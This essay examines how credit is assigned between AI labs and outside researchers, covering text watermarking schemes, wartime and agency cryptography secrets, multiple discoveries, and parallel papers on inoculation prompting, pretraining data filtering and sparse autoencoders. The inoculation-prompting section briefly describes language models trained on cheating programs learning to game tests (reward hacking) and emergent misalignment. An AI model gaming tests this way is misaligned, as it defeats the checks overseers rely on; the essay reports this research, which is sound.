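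It is less clear how far the rules affect safety papers. ITdaily reports that DeepMind blocked some papers revealing vulnerabilities in other companies' AI systems, to avoid seeming "hostile". Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* also mentions research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models and work in which Google's own models performed worse. Finding vulnerabilities in language models is safety research by most definitions, so if this account is right, DeepMind held back some safety papers. The FT also reported that a person close to DeepMind denied that the company blocks papers on security vulnerabilities. These summaries don't identify or count the blocked papers, or show that the embargo covers less commercially sensitive safety work, such as a study of how to read a model's internal activity.

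If the scientists' account is right, the rules also skew which safety results get published. A paper showing that Gemini is easier to manipulate than a rival could embarrass Google, and a paper showing the opposite could look like an attack on the rival. An outside group that published either result might seem to be the only one to have found it.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that the restrictions have lasted. Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, said in an interview for *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* (Albergotti, 2026) that because of commercial pressure some things "can't be shared quite as openly anymore". Albergotti writes that AI companies in general now withhold research they might once have published. He doesn't describe the rules at OpenAI or Anthropic, so his article isn't evidence that either lab imposes a six-month hold.

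People at the top labs tend to tell Albergotti that secrecy makes little difference to progress, because researchers change employers so often that the work might as well be public. Nolan's figures, from a company called Zeki Data that tracks technical staff through public information, support the claim about changing employers. Of the researchers and advanced engineers who had left DeepMind in the previous 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic and 14% to OpenAI. Hassabis evidently thinks secrecy does slow research down, but he didn't estimate how much.

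When staff move, they carry unpublished ideas from one lab to another, but mostly not to universities. Two labs may publish similar results because one hired from the other, and their papers will not show this debt because there was no paper to cite.

### Text watermarking, 2022 to 2026

The history of text watermarking shows both kinds of distortion, and the people involved have publicly explained enough of it for outsiders to follow. A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token and usually uses a random number to choose among the plausible ones. The watermarks compared here use a secret key to influence that choice, leaving a pattern that readers can't see but someone with the key can detect.

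In *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, a 2026 blog post, Scott Aaronson recalls that in autumn 2022 he worked out a scheme for watermarking the output of large language models. As far as he knows, it was the first such proposal. Aaronson, a university computer scientist, was working at OpenAI at the time. He gave many talks about the scheme, including at Anthropic, and his colleague Hendrik Kirchner implemented and tested it. OpenAI's leaders decided not to deploy it. Aaronson says this was mostly because they worried that customers would dislike the idea and switch to a competitor whose model had no watermark.

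For each possible next token, Aaronson's scheme uses the key and the preceding few tokens to compute a number r between 0 and 1. This number looks random, but anyone with the key can compute it again. If p is the probability that the model gave the token, the scheme chooses the token with the largest value of

r^(1/p)

Suppose the model gives "cold" a probability of 0.6 and "wet" 0.4, and that r is 0.3 for "cold" and 0.9 for "wet". The two values are about 0.13 and 0.77, so the model writes "wet". Averaged over all possible keys, it would still write "cold" 60% of the time, so the watermark need not make the text worse.

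The detector recomputes r for each token in a text and adds up −ln(1 − r). Ordinary text scores 1 per token on average. The word "wet" in the example scores 2.3. Watermarked text scores higher overall than ordinary text because the scheme tends to choose tokens with a high r. Liu, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Watermarkable Multi-Draft Speculative Sampling via Poisson Processes*, give an equivalent version that adds random noise called Gumbel noise to the model's preferences. Researchers call the scheme the Gumbel watermark because of this noise.

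The preprint that Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland first posted in January 2023 works differently. Their program uses the previous token to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. In the simplest version the model may choose only green tokens, which goes wrong when a single continuation is right, as when "Obama" has to follow "Barack". Their main version instead raises the scores of all green tokens by a fixed amount, so a red token can still win if it is by far the likeliest. The detector counts green tokens and measures how far the count exceeds what chance would produce:

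z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

G is the number of green tokens, T is the total number of tokens, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. If half the vocabulary is green, an ordinary 200-token text should contain about 100 green tokens. In one of the researchers' tests, watermarked texts of that length contained 159.5 on average, which gives a z of about 8.4. The researchers treat a z above 4 as a detection and expect about three in 100,000 ordinary texts to exceed it.

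Google DeepMind published its watermarking method, SynthID-Text, in *Nature* in October 2024. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a knockout tournament. The model first draws a set of candidate tokens according to its own probabilities, with repeats allowed. The key and the last four tokens determine a score of 0 or 1 for each candidate. The candidates compete in pairs, the higher score wins, and ties are broken at random. The winners are paired again with new scores until one token is left. The detector averages the scores of the tokens in a text, and the average should be high if the tokens were chosen this way.

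With two candidates in each match, the tournament preserves the model's probabilities on average, as Aaronson's scheme does. Google's researchers found their watermark easier to detect than the Gumbel watermark in texts of the same length, especially when the model had few plausible tokens. They also compared nearly 20 million watermarked and unwatermarked responses from Gemini, Google's chatbot, and found no significant difference in users' ratings.

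Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works*, posted on 14 August 2026, describes the watermark as a version of SynthID-Text.

| Scheme | Main public record | What the key does | Model's probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aaronson, at OpenAI | Talks and blog posts, from 2022 | Replaces the random number that picks the token | Preserved on average |
| Kirchenbauer and colleagues | Preprint, January 2023 | Makes green tokens more likely | Changed |
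| Dathathri and colleagues, at Google DeepMind | *Nature* paper, October 2024 | Decides the matches between candidates | Preserved on average in the version Gemini uses |
| Anthropic | Web page, August 2026 | A version of the same tournament method | Preserved on average |

### Credit for the watermark

Kirchenbauer and colleagues mention Aaronson's project as concurrent work whose details were not yet available. Aaronson had already described the idea in a lecture he posted on his blog on 28 November 2022, eight weeks before the first version of their preprint. They could have known that OpenAI was working on a watermark without knowing how it chose tokens. The two schemes choose tokens by quite different rules, so the Maryland group probably developed its method independently, although Aaronson's post may have encouraged them to hurry.

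Dathathri and colleagues present the tournament as new but acknowledge that other parts of their scheme come from earlier work. For example, they cite both Aaronson and the Maryland group for the step that turns the last few tokens into a source of pseudorandom numbers. They also use the Gumbel watermark as a baseline. In his post, Aaronson makes a stronger claim, describing SynthID as "based on" his scheme and as "something very similar" to it.

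These accounts disagree more about which part of the scheme matters most than about the facts. DeepMind's method shares Aaronson's idea of keeping the model's probabilities while replacing the source of randomness, but it has its own rule for picking the token. The *Nature* paper is good evidence that the team borrowed parts of its method, but it doesn't show whether the team would have designed a similar watermark without Aaronson's work.

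Anthropic places its watermark in a "family of approaches that go back to a proposal by Scott Aaronson in 2022" and names DeepMind's paper as the source of the technique it uses. Some people at Anthropic had heard about Aaronson's scheme years earlier, when he gave a talk there, but the talk may have had nothing to do with the company's choice in 2026.

Anthropic's explanation was voluntary, and a company can use a method in a product without saying where it came from. Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude’s Text*, a law firm's note, reports that the company disclosed the change in a help centre update rather than a product announcement. The page that credits DeepMind and Aaronson answers questions the company had received about the watermark. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the watermark covers at least 16 Claude models. A count of citations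 in the company's papers would miss both this very large-scale use of a borrowed method and the credit given on the help page.

A search limited to papers would also miss Aaronson's part, since he never wrote one. He says that he "shirked" this duty, and that by the time he sat down to write, the field had absorbed his scheme and moved past it. By his account, OpenAI's decision was about deploying the watermark. He doesn't say that anyone stopped him from publishing, so the case isn't evidence of a publication hold at OpenAI.

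Aaronson's scheme still influenced people. *Authorship and the Politics and Ethics of LLM Watermarks* (2024) reports that its author first learned about watermarks from Aaronson's slides and blog. Liu and colleagues cite the scheme as "Aaronson and Kirchner, 2023", so a reader relying on that date would place it in the same year as the Maryland preprint, although the scheme is older.

Memories of talks are weaker evidence than a dated record. In a comment under Aaronson's 2026 post, a reader recalls hearing him speak about the watermark at Johns Hopkins but isn't sure whether this was in 2021 or 2022. According to Aaronson, the scheme didn't exist in 2021. If the dispute had been about who had the idea before January 2023, the blog post would have been far better evidence than the listener's memory.

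### Two secrets in cryptography

Aaronson talked openly about his unpublished work. Cryptography has two well-known cases in which an organisation kept a discovery secret for about twenty years or more. The public history of each discovery was wrong until the organisation or one of its researchers disclosed it.

Public-key cryptography lets people communicate securely without first agreeing on a secret key. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea in 1976, along with a way for two people to create a shared key over an open line. In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman announced RSA, a practical system for public-key encryption. Academics credited these five and Ralph Merkle, who had worked on the problem independently.

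Researchers at GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, had worked out public-key encryption earlier. James Ellis showed in an internal report in January 1970 that it was possible in principle. Clifford Cocks found a method very close to RSA in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found the equivalent of Diffie and Hellman's key exchange in 1974. GCHQ said nothing publicly until December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died, when it released the internal papers and Cocks described the work in a public talk.

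The released papers showed that GCHQ had developed public-key encryption and key exchange before the American academics did. They didn't show that the academics owed GCHQ anything, and the usual view is still that the two groups worked independently. The academics published first, and public-key cryptography initially spread through their papers. They also invented digital signatures, which let a recipient check who sent a message and which the GCHQ papers did not contain.

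Secrecy also hid Ellis's use of earlier work. He wrote a history of the work in 1987, which GCHQ released ten years later. In it, he explained that an old report from the Bell telephone company had changed his mind about whether the idea was possible. Its author had proposed during the Second World War that the receiver could protect a telephone call by adding noise to the line and then subtracting it. The Bell report was as obscure as Ellis's own, and nobody could have learned of the connection from published references.

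The other case is the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that IBM designed with advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American counterpart of GCHQ. The US government published the design in 1975 and adopted it as a standard in 1977, without explaining how the designers had chosen the cipher's central tables. Some outside experts suspected that the NSA had used the tables to hide a weakness in the cipher.

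In 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, a way to attack ciphers by tracking how small differences in the input affect the output. They found that DES resisted the attack unusually well, and that even small changes to its tables could make it much weaker. Don Coppersmith, one of DES's designers at IBM, wrote in the *IBM Journal of Research and Development* in 1994 that the team had known about the attack by 1974 and had designed the tables to withstand it. After discussions with the NSA, IBM had kept the reasoning secret because publishing it would have revealed the attack.

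Coppersmith's account is easier to check than most claims of earlier knowledge. He published the rules the designers had followed, and anyone could compare them with tables that had been public since 1975. Tables chosen by chance were very unlikely to satisfy all the rules, and IBM could not have altered the tables after Biham and Shamir's paper appeared. To accept GCHQ's claim, outsiders had to trust the dates on the agency's own documents. That trust was reasonable, since several people's accounts agreed and the technical papers were detailed, but the agency had held the documents throughout.

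### "We already had this internally"

Both cryptographic claims were true, and Aaronson's very probably is too. But these examples are famous because they have good evidence behind them, so they don't show that such claims are usually true. People forget the many times someone at a company looked at a new paper and said, sincerely or not, that their team had thought of it a year earlier.

A lab can easily claim that it had a method before the method was published, and an outsider can rarely disprove it. The lab's researchers can also easily come to believe the claim themselves. A team that once spent ten minutes discussing whether a model's internal activity might reveal false answers may later misremember having had a method for detecting them.

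Suppose, using invented numbers, that a lab already had one in ten of the results that outsiders publish in its area. Someone at the lab says so about 90% of those results, but also about 30% of the others, because they remember a similar discussion. Out of 100 outside papers, the lab would correctly claim to have had 9 results and wrongly claim to have had 27, so its claims would be true a quarter of the time. Hearing such a claim should therefore raise a reader's estimate that the lab had the result from 10% to 25%, which is still too low to be a good reason for changing the account of where an idea came from.

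A dated public record changes this because a lab that didn't have the result would hardly ever be able to produce one. The record also has to contain the disputed result. Aaronson's 2022 lecture supports his claim to an early watermarking scheme, for instance, but it would be no use to someone claiming that OpenAI had invented the Maryland group's green and red lists. (Anthropic's comments from 2022 on sparse autoencoders, a method for studying the inside of a model, come up in a later section.)

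Former employees could sometimes confirm or contradict a lab's claim, but their contracts may discourage them. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that some DeepMind researchers in Britain are protesting against a clause that bars them from ever criticising the company. In late October 2026, a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. Google has also removed the post-employment restriction from new hires' contracts, but has not changed existing ones.

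That clause covers criticism rather than scientific papers, but a former researcher might reasonably worry that saying DeepMind took an idea from a university would break it. British law overrides such clauses for certain public-interest disclosures, such as reports of crimes or dangers to health and safety, but a complaint about who deserved credit for a method would seldom qualify.

Even if a lab can prove that it had a result before a university published it, the university group still deserves credit for making the result public. The lab also owes the group credit for anything it took from the paper to finish a rough version of its own. Funders of safety research have reason to value a university result that a lab already had, if the lab was never going to publish it.

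### Unpublished findings and a chatbot

In a dispute from September 2026, the outside group, rather than the lab as is usual, claimed to have had the unpublished work first. The dispute concerned biology rather than AI safety. Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*). A group in Copenhagen said it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to the New York Times article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*

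The group's claim needs the same scrutiny as a lab's. Four years of laboratory notebooks could show that the researchers had studied the system before the announcement, and a saved conversation could show what they had told Claude and when. Those records would show that the group reached the findings first, but not that Anthropic's discovery used those findings.

Typing a finding into a chatbot doesn't show it to the company's researchers, and Claude wouldn't ordinarily carry what one user told it into someone else's conversation. The Copenhagen findings could have contributed by that route only if someone at Anthropic had read them, or if the company had trained a model on the conversation and then used that model, or a successor, in the enzyme work.

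Anthropic can check these possibilities much more easily than the Copenhagen group can, because it knows which conversations it used for training and which model its researchers worked with. The group can prove what it sent, but it would need Anthropic's records to find out where the material went.

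## Results developed at the same time

GCHQ and the American academics worked out public-key cryptography separately, and the history of science has many similar cases. Sociologists call them multiple discoveries, or multiples. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 of them in the paper *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, and by 1961 Merton had collected 264. Merton (1963) noted that historians, lawyers, engineers, Marxists and anti-Marxists had all repeatedly pointed out that multiples occur, which makes the observation a multiple too.

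Merton himself went further, proposing that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", as quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, a blog post about his work. He thought the discoveries that needed a special explanation were those with a single discoverer. Henry Cavendish, for example, kept many of his findings to himself, and other people later made the same discoveries independently. Brooke, in the London Review of Books, describes Merton's further argument that scientists' concern for priority shows that single discoveries would have been multiples if one scientist had not got there first. That concern is weaker evidence than Cavendish's papers, since it shows only that scientists expect competition.

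One objection to the lists is that many of the "multiples" on them are not the same discovery. Michaël Bikard, who studies innovation, writes in the business school magazine INSEAD Knowledge that critics harshly criticized Ogburn and Thomas for being imprecise about what counted. In Thomas Kuhn's 1959 study of energy conservation, a standard example, about a dozen people reached parts of the idea within a few decades, but they had not all found the same thing.

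The number of discoveries that count as simultaneous therefore depends on how broadly we describe them. Aaronson and the Maryland group both invented "a watermark for language models", but their rules for choosing tokens have little in common. Anyone who calls two safety papers parallel should specify which part is the same.

### How common and how close parallel results are

Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* describes how Bikard tried to search more systematically for simultaneous discoveries. He looked for pairs of papers that later authors frequently cite together in the same parenthesis, on the theory that the field treats such papers as sources of one idea. His program found 10,927 pairs in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. The paired papers were similar in wording and close in date, and journals had often printed them back to back.

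This method improves on a sociologist's list because people who know the subject judge whether two results are the same. As Clancy points out, it can't easily be used to measure how common multiples are. It will also miss pairs in which the field forgot one of the papers, and a shared citation doesn't show that the two groups worked without contact. When a journal prints two papers together, their matching dates reflect the editors' decision and are very weak evidence of when each group finished.

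Simultaneous results are easier to identify in structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public repository, the Protein Data Bank. Two teams studying the same protein are looking for the same answer, so there is little doubt that their results count as the same. Teams also deposit a structure before its release, and according to the appendix to Hill and Stein's *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025), scientists prefer to delay the release as long as possible to keep their advantage. The repository's records can therefore show that a second team had finished before the first team's structure became public.

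Hill and Stein used these records to identify races and compare the winners with the teams they had beaten, or "scooped". The scooped teams were less likely to publish in top journals, and their papers received 21% fewer citations. Scientists had guessed that a scooped project would lose 59% of its citations, according to Kellogg Insight (2025), a magazine from the business school where Hill works. In a 2023 draft of the study, scooped teams were only 2.6% less likely to publish at all.

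In structural biology, a second paper with the same result is to be expected after a close race, because the losing team nearly always publishes. A lab paper that follows a similar preprint is not suspicious merely because it exists. However, everybody in structural biology can name the proteins whose shapes are still unknown, while AI safety researchers choose among less clearly defined problems, and there seems to be no comparable count for their field.

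### Prior odds in a crowded field

These findings matter most for the prior odds between use and parallel work. Suppose that a university group posts a preprint, and that n other teams are working on the problem. If each has an independent chance p of publishing a similar result within three months without using the preprint, the chance that at least one does so is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each team independently has a 2% chance (an invented figure) of matching the university group's result, the chance that at least one team matches it is about 6% for three teams and 55% for forty. This combined chance is the relevant one if the university group would have noticed a match with any of the teams.

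Suppose also that there is a 10% chance that some team builds on the preprint and publishes within the same three months. Ignoring cases where both kinds of paper appear, the odds that a later paper built on the preprint rather than being developed in parallel are about 10 to 6 in the quiet field and 10 to 55 in the crowded one. Before any other evidence, the probability that it built on the preprint is then 63% in the quiet field and 15% in the crowded one. But a crowded field also has more people reading preprints. If that raises the initial 10% chance to 30%, the probability in the crowded field becomes 35%.

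Teams don't choose their problems independently. Hill and Stein's *Race to the Bottom* presents a model in which the most promising projects attract the most teams. The results people most want credit for are therefore often ones several groups were likely to reach. A striking new paper can also prompt many teams to start follow-up work in the same month, so if one of them has just published, others are probably about to.

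### An argument from close dates

Near-simultaneous results often lead people to argue as follows:

1. A lab and a university group published similar results within weeks of each other.
2. Neither group used the other's work.
3. The lab therefore owes nothing to outside work.
4. The outside work therefore made no difference.

When a lab's paper and an academic preprint come out at nearly the same time, it is reasonable to infer that the lab did not build its whole project on the public preprint. But the publication dates are not good evidence of independence if someone at the lab had learned of the academic work before its release.

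Two papers can also appear within weeks of each other because one group heard about the other's work and hurried to publish. Hill and Stein found that scientists in the most competitive protein races deposited their results two months sooner than scientists working on lower-priority proteins, and that their work was of lower quality. They measured the effect of a crowded race rather than of news about a particular rival, but the motive to hurry is the same.

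If the two groups did work independently of each other, that shows only that the lab didn't rely on the rival preprint. The lab may still owe something to outside work, because both groups may have drawn on the same source, possibly a university paper.

The last step is mistaken because what the lab owed is different from what the field gained. A lab that publishes sooner because of a university group owes that group no intellectual debt, even though everyone else gets the result earlier.

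The step also fails in cases of overdetermination, where two causes are at work and either alone would have been enough. (In preemption, discussed at the start, the backup cause never produces the effect.) Suppose a university group publishes a result on 1 June and a lab publishes the same result on 15 June, each without using the other's work. No other team would have reached it before 1 December.

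| Groups working on the problem | Result first published |
|---|---|
| University and lab | 1 June |
| University only | 1 June |
| Lab only | 15 June |
| Neither | 1 December |

The result would have come two weeks later without the university group and no later without the lab, but 26 weeks later without both. Someone who tests each group separately will conclude that the two contributed two weeks between them, and a funder who cut both grants on that basis would delay the result by 26 weeks.

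The standard way economists divide a joint contribution is the Shapley value, which averages what each participant adds over every order in which they could have joined. The university group adds 26 weeks if it comes first and 2 if it comes after the lab, for an average of 14. The lab adds 24 weeks if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, for an average of 12. The shares now add up to 26 weeks. The Shapley value is a convention for sharing credit and doesn't measure what one more grant would achieve.

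Close publication dates lower the credit a university group deserves for speeding up a result, provided that the lab would have published on the same date without the group's work. If the lab was certain to publish on 15 June and the group published two weeks earlier, a funder choosing whether to support that group should count two weeks. Many funding decisions are of this kind. But if the lab hurried because it heard about the group's preprint, and would otherwise have published on 15 August, the group's work saved about eleven weeks. Both estimates are valid only if the lab would have published at all, and they cover only the part of the result that both the lab and the group reached.

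### Inoculation prompting, October 2025

Two safety papers from October 2025 are unusually well documented. Both address the problem that a language model trained on flawed examples learns the flaws. For example, a model trained on programs that cheat by working only on the test they have to pass learns to cheat. Both groups proposed asking for the bad behaviour in the training prompts and leaving that request out when the model is in use. Because the prompt already accounts for the cheating, training does less to make cheating the model's normal behaviour.

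Both papers are called *Inoculation Prompting*. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) did their work at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a non-profit. The paper by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) counts as the lab's, though only two of its eleven authors worked at Anthropic. Two were Anthropic Fellows, five came from MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, and the others were at Constellation and Redwood Research. No author appears on both papers.

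The dates are close because the groups arranged them. *Inoculation prompting*, a joint post on the forum LessWrong, announced both papers on the same day. According to a footnote, the groups learned of each other too late for a merger to make sense, but agreed to coordinate the name and the release. The close dates therefore don't show when either group had the idea or finished its experiments. Wichers and colleagues submitted their first version to arXiv on 6 October, but Anthropic's page for the paper gives 16 October, so a reader who relied on the lab's website would date the paper ten days too late.

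Each group cites the other's paper as concurrent work, but the acknowledgements show that they were in contact. Tan and colleagues, the outside group, thank Samuel Marks, one of the lab paper's two Anthropic authors, for feedback and discussions. Wichers and colleagues, who wrote the lab paper, credit Daniel Tan with suggesting the name "inoculation prompting" once the two groups discovered that they were testing the same idea.

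The two October papers may also have a common source. Earlier in 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues had reported "emergent misalignment", in which a model trained to write insecure code also behaves badly in unrelated situations. This didn't happen if the training prompts asked for insecure code for educational purposes, which is close to inoculation prompting. Both October papers cite this work. Tan and Niels Warncke, who co-wrote it, also co-wrote the non-profit's paper, so that paper's connection to the earlier work is strong.

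It is less clear that the lab's project started from the paper by Betley and colleagues. Wichers and colleagues cite it among related work, which could mean that they read it late. In a comment under the joint post, someone from the project recalls that the original theory was to keep the model obedient by making its instructions match the behaviour that training rewarded. If that memory is right, the two groups may have reached the technique from different ideas. If Betley and colleagues' paper did prompt the lab's project, the lab owes something to Tan and Warncke for that paper, though it owes little to their later one.

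The two papers overlap only partly. In one test, Tan and colleagues trained a model on answers that were always in Spanish and in capital letters. When they trained it with the prompt that it always speaks Spanish, it learned to use capitals but still answered in English. Wichers and colleagues focused on whether a model could still learn the useful skill in flawed data. With two of their four prompts, a model became better at coding than it had been before training, although every program it had trained on was a cheat.

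The groups also disagreed about mixed data. In the comments, a member of Tan's group argued that the method would work much less well if only some of the examples contained the bad behaviour, as had happened in their experiments with hidden triggers. A member of Wichers' group replied that a single prompt had worked well on an even mixture of honest and cheating programs. Either group could have supplied the basic technique alone, but this disagreement emerged only because both had done the work.

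### Filtering training data, August 2025

In the other case, two groups tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of language models by removing it from their training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, from the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, released *Deep Ignorance* on 8 August 2025. Anthropic published Chen, Tucker and colleagues' *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* on 19 August.

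O'Brien and colleagues wanted safeguards for models that anyone can download and modify. They filtered out documents related to biological threats and trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. Their filtered models did not recover the missing knowledge even after 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, making them more than ten times as resistant as existing methods.

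Chen and colleagues covered chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons as well. They compared six ways of detecting harmful documents and then trained pairs of models with and without filtering. On a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, where guessing would score 25%, filtering reduced accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%. That removes a third of the model's advantage over guessing:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33

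Eleven days is far too short for this project, so Anthropic almost certainly did not begin it after reading the preprint. Chen and colleagues also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for several of their detectors, although Anthropic had released two newer generations by then, which suggests an earlier start. Some researchers at Anthropic could still have heard about the outside project earlier, since O'Brien and colleagues thank 21 people for discussions, but there is no public evidence that they did.

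The outside work could also have affected when Anthropic published. On 14 August, Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quoted Stella Biderman of EleutherAI on whether the labs filtered their data in this way: "They could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it". Anthropic's post appeared five days later. A team with finished experiments could write a post in that time, but it could just as easily have scheduled the post weeks before, so the dates don't show whether the outside work affected the timing.

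The two papers have no authors in common, but they share several sources. Both groups tested their models with WMDP, a public set of questions about hazardous knowledge, and both cite research showing that it is hard to remove knowledge from a model after training. Both also cite a 2023 paper by Tomek Korbak and colleagues on training language models with human preferences. Korbak is an author of *Deep Ignorance*, and Ethan Perez, another author of the 2023 paper, is an author of Anthropic's post. Filtering was an old idea by 2025, and several companies had mentioned doing it. In its announcement of *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI objected that none of them described their methods.

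The claim that the outside work made no difference is weakest here. Both groups showed that filtering can reduce dangerous knowledge with little or no damage to other abilities. Only O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the knowledge stays out when someone trains the model further. Chen and colleagues list this kind of test as future work and cite *Deep Ignorance* for it. Whatever Anthropic had done internally, outsiders got the test result from O'Brien and colleagues, who also released their models for others to study.

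In their Anthropic post, Chen and colleagues cite *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien and colleagues, and call it concurrent. The ICLR 2026 version of *Deep Ignorance* does not include the post in its reference list, although the post came out a month before the conference's September deadline. The ordinary explanation is that nobody added a blog post to an already very long list, though critics might well have called the omission strategic if a lab had left out a university paper in this way.

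### What "concurrent work" asserts

Authors often use "concurrent work" to mean only that two projects overlapped in time, but readers tend to think it means that the authors did not know about the other paper, or at least did not use it. Wichers and colleagues apply the label to a paper by Azarbal and colleagues on inoculation prompting in reinforcement learning. The two papers share three authors, including Wichers, so here the label cannot mean that the authors were unaware of the other work.

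A paper can also start out as concurrent work and later become a source. In August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues described an April study by Maini and colleagues as concurrent. In the ICLR version of their paper, they ran experiments on Maini and colleagues' models and used the results to revise a hypothesis from that study. The label "concurrent" may still be fair as a description of how the project began, but readers who see only that label would miss what the final paper owes to the earlier study.

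Outsiders can use dates to partly check whether two projects overlapped, but they can't tell from dates what the authors had read or heard. The authors know this best, although they may forget a conversation or be unaware of what a colleague passed on. The other group knows whom it sent drafts to and where it gave talks, so it can sometimes contradict a false claim of independence.

The label is therefore stronger evidence when both groups use it. Tan and colleagues would have had good reason to object if they believed the lab had taken the technique from them, but they described the lab's paper as concurrent. That makes borrowing less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the groups were friendly and had coordinated their release, and Tan and colleagues could not know everything the other group had heard. In the filtering case, only Anthropic applied the label to the other group's paper,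 so the time needed to train the models is much better evidence of independence than the label.

Authors could make the claim easier to check by saying when they learned of the other work and what they changed afterwards. The joint post on inoculation prompting partly does this, saying that the groups learned of each other "late enough in the research process", but it gives no date. If a lab wrote that it heard about a preprint in August, after its main experiments, the other group could check that date against its own emails.

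## The case of sparse autoencoders, 2022 to 2024

On 4 October 2023 Anthropic published a method for splitting a language model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. Outside researchers had posted a paper on much the same method the month before. Both papers resembled *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, an interim report that the AI safety start-up Conjecture had released in December 2022. Although Conjecture was neither a university nor a non-profit, it wasn't a frontier lab either, so the same question arises about what Anthropic owed it. Outsiders can reconstruct this case in more detail than most because the people involved commented on one another's work in public.

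All three groups used a sparse autoencoder. A model's activity at one point in its calculation is a long list of numbers. In some parts of the model each number is the output of one neuron, and single neurons are often hard to interpret. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's October paper, describe a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A sparse autoencoder is a separate, smaller network that learns to describe each list as a combination of a few "features" from a large set. Ideally each feature has a single meaning, such as text in Arabic script. Training adjusts the autoencoder to minimise

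loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

Here x is the original list and x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, so ‖x − x̂‖² is the reconstruction error. The f's are the strengths of the m features and can't be negative. Their sum is a sparsity penalty, and λ sets how much it counts. The autoencoder can keep the penalty low by leaving most features at zero.

A commenter on Conjecture's report gave an example of the trade-off. Suppose one feature has to reproduce the number 2, and the penalty's weight, λ, is 1. The loss for an output of g is then (2 − g)² + g, which is lowest at g = 1.5. The penalty that gets the autoencoder to use few features also makes it undershoot.

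### From *Toy Models* to Claude 3 Sonnet

On 14 September 2022 Anthropic published Elhage, Hume and colleagues' *Toy Models of Superposition*. It showed how a small network can represent more features than it has neurons if only a few are active at once. Bricken and colleagues recall that it proposed three strategies for finding interpretable features: train models without superposition, use dictionary learning on ordinary models, or combine the two. Dictionary learning describes data as combinations of a few items from a large learned set, and a sparse autoencoder is a simple way to do it.

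Three months later Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge posted the interim report for Conjecture. A forum digest for the week of 12–18 December 2022 lists it. The three made artificial data from 512 known features in only 256 dimensions, and an autoencoder recovered the features. This slightly surprised them, because an autoencoder might have reconstructed the data well using the wrong features. Their results on a real language model were unclear, but they published anyway so that others could build on the method.

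In *Minor sparse coding update*, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge described further work from January and February 2023. A much smaller language model gave results closer to those on artificial data. Some of its features had simple descriptions, such as Greek letters or the full stop after "Mr" and "Dr", while others still mixed unrelated things.

Meanwhile Tristan Hume, an Anthropic researcher and a core contributor to *Toy Models*, had commented under the interim report that Anthropic had been "working on very similar things", also using autoencoders. He can't have written this before mid-December 2022. He probably wrote it before 30 April 2023, when Sharkey's group posted the slides on its further work, because Sharkey's reply to Hume described better ways to start the training as ideas he had been thinking about, and the slides list that work as done.

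A forum post of 2 June 2023, *Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, reported that outside researchers had reproduced the results on artificial data, and that Trenton Bricken at Anthropic had replicated them too.

In September 2023, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues applied the method to two public language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. Their features scored as easier to interpret than those from several other methods on an automated test designed by OpenAI researchers. The paper's reference list wrongly dates Conjecture's report to 2023.

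Bricken and colleagues followed on 4 October with a study of a one-layer language model, focusing on 4,096 features from a layer of 512 neurons. On 21 May 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues) extended the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models. Its largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. The paper's co-authors included Hoagy Cunningham, the first author of the September paper, who was by then at Anthropic.

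### What the participants say

Bricken and colleagues write that the outside reports "independently investigated" sparse autoencoders in response to *Toy Models*, an earlier Anthropic paper. "Independently" here means that the outside researchers worked independently of Anthropic, though a hurried reader could take it to mean that Anthropic had worked independently of Conjecture.

Anthropic's paper also calls its autoencoder "similar to" the one that Sharkey's group used, without explaining the resemblance. Its related-work section is more generous, saying that Sharkey and colleagues "deserve credit" for focusing on the approach when Anthropic was exploring it as one of several. The paper also describes Conjecture's language model as having one layer, although it had six. Whoever wrote that passage probably wasn't checking it closely against the interim report.

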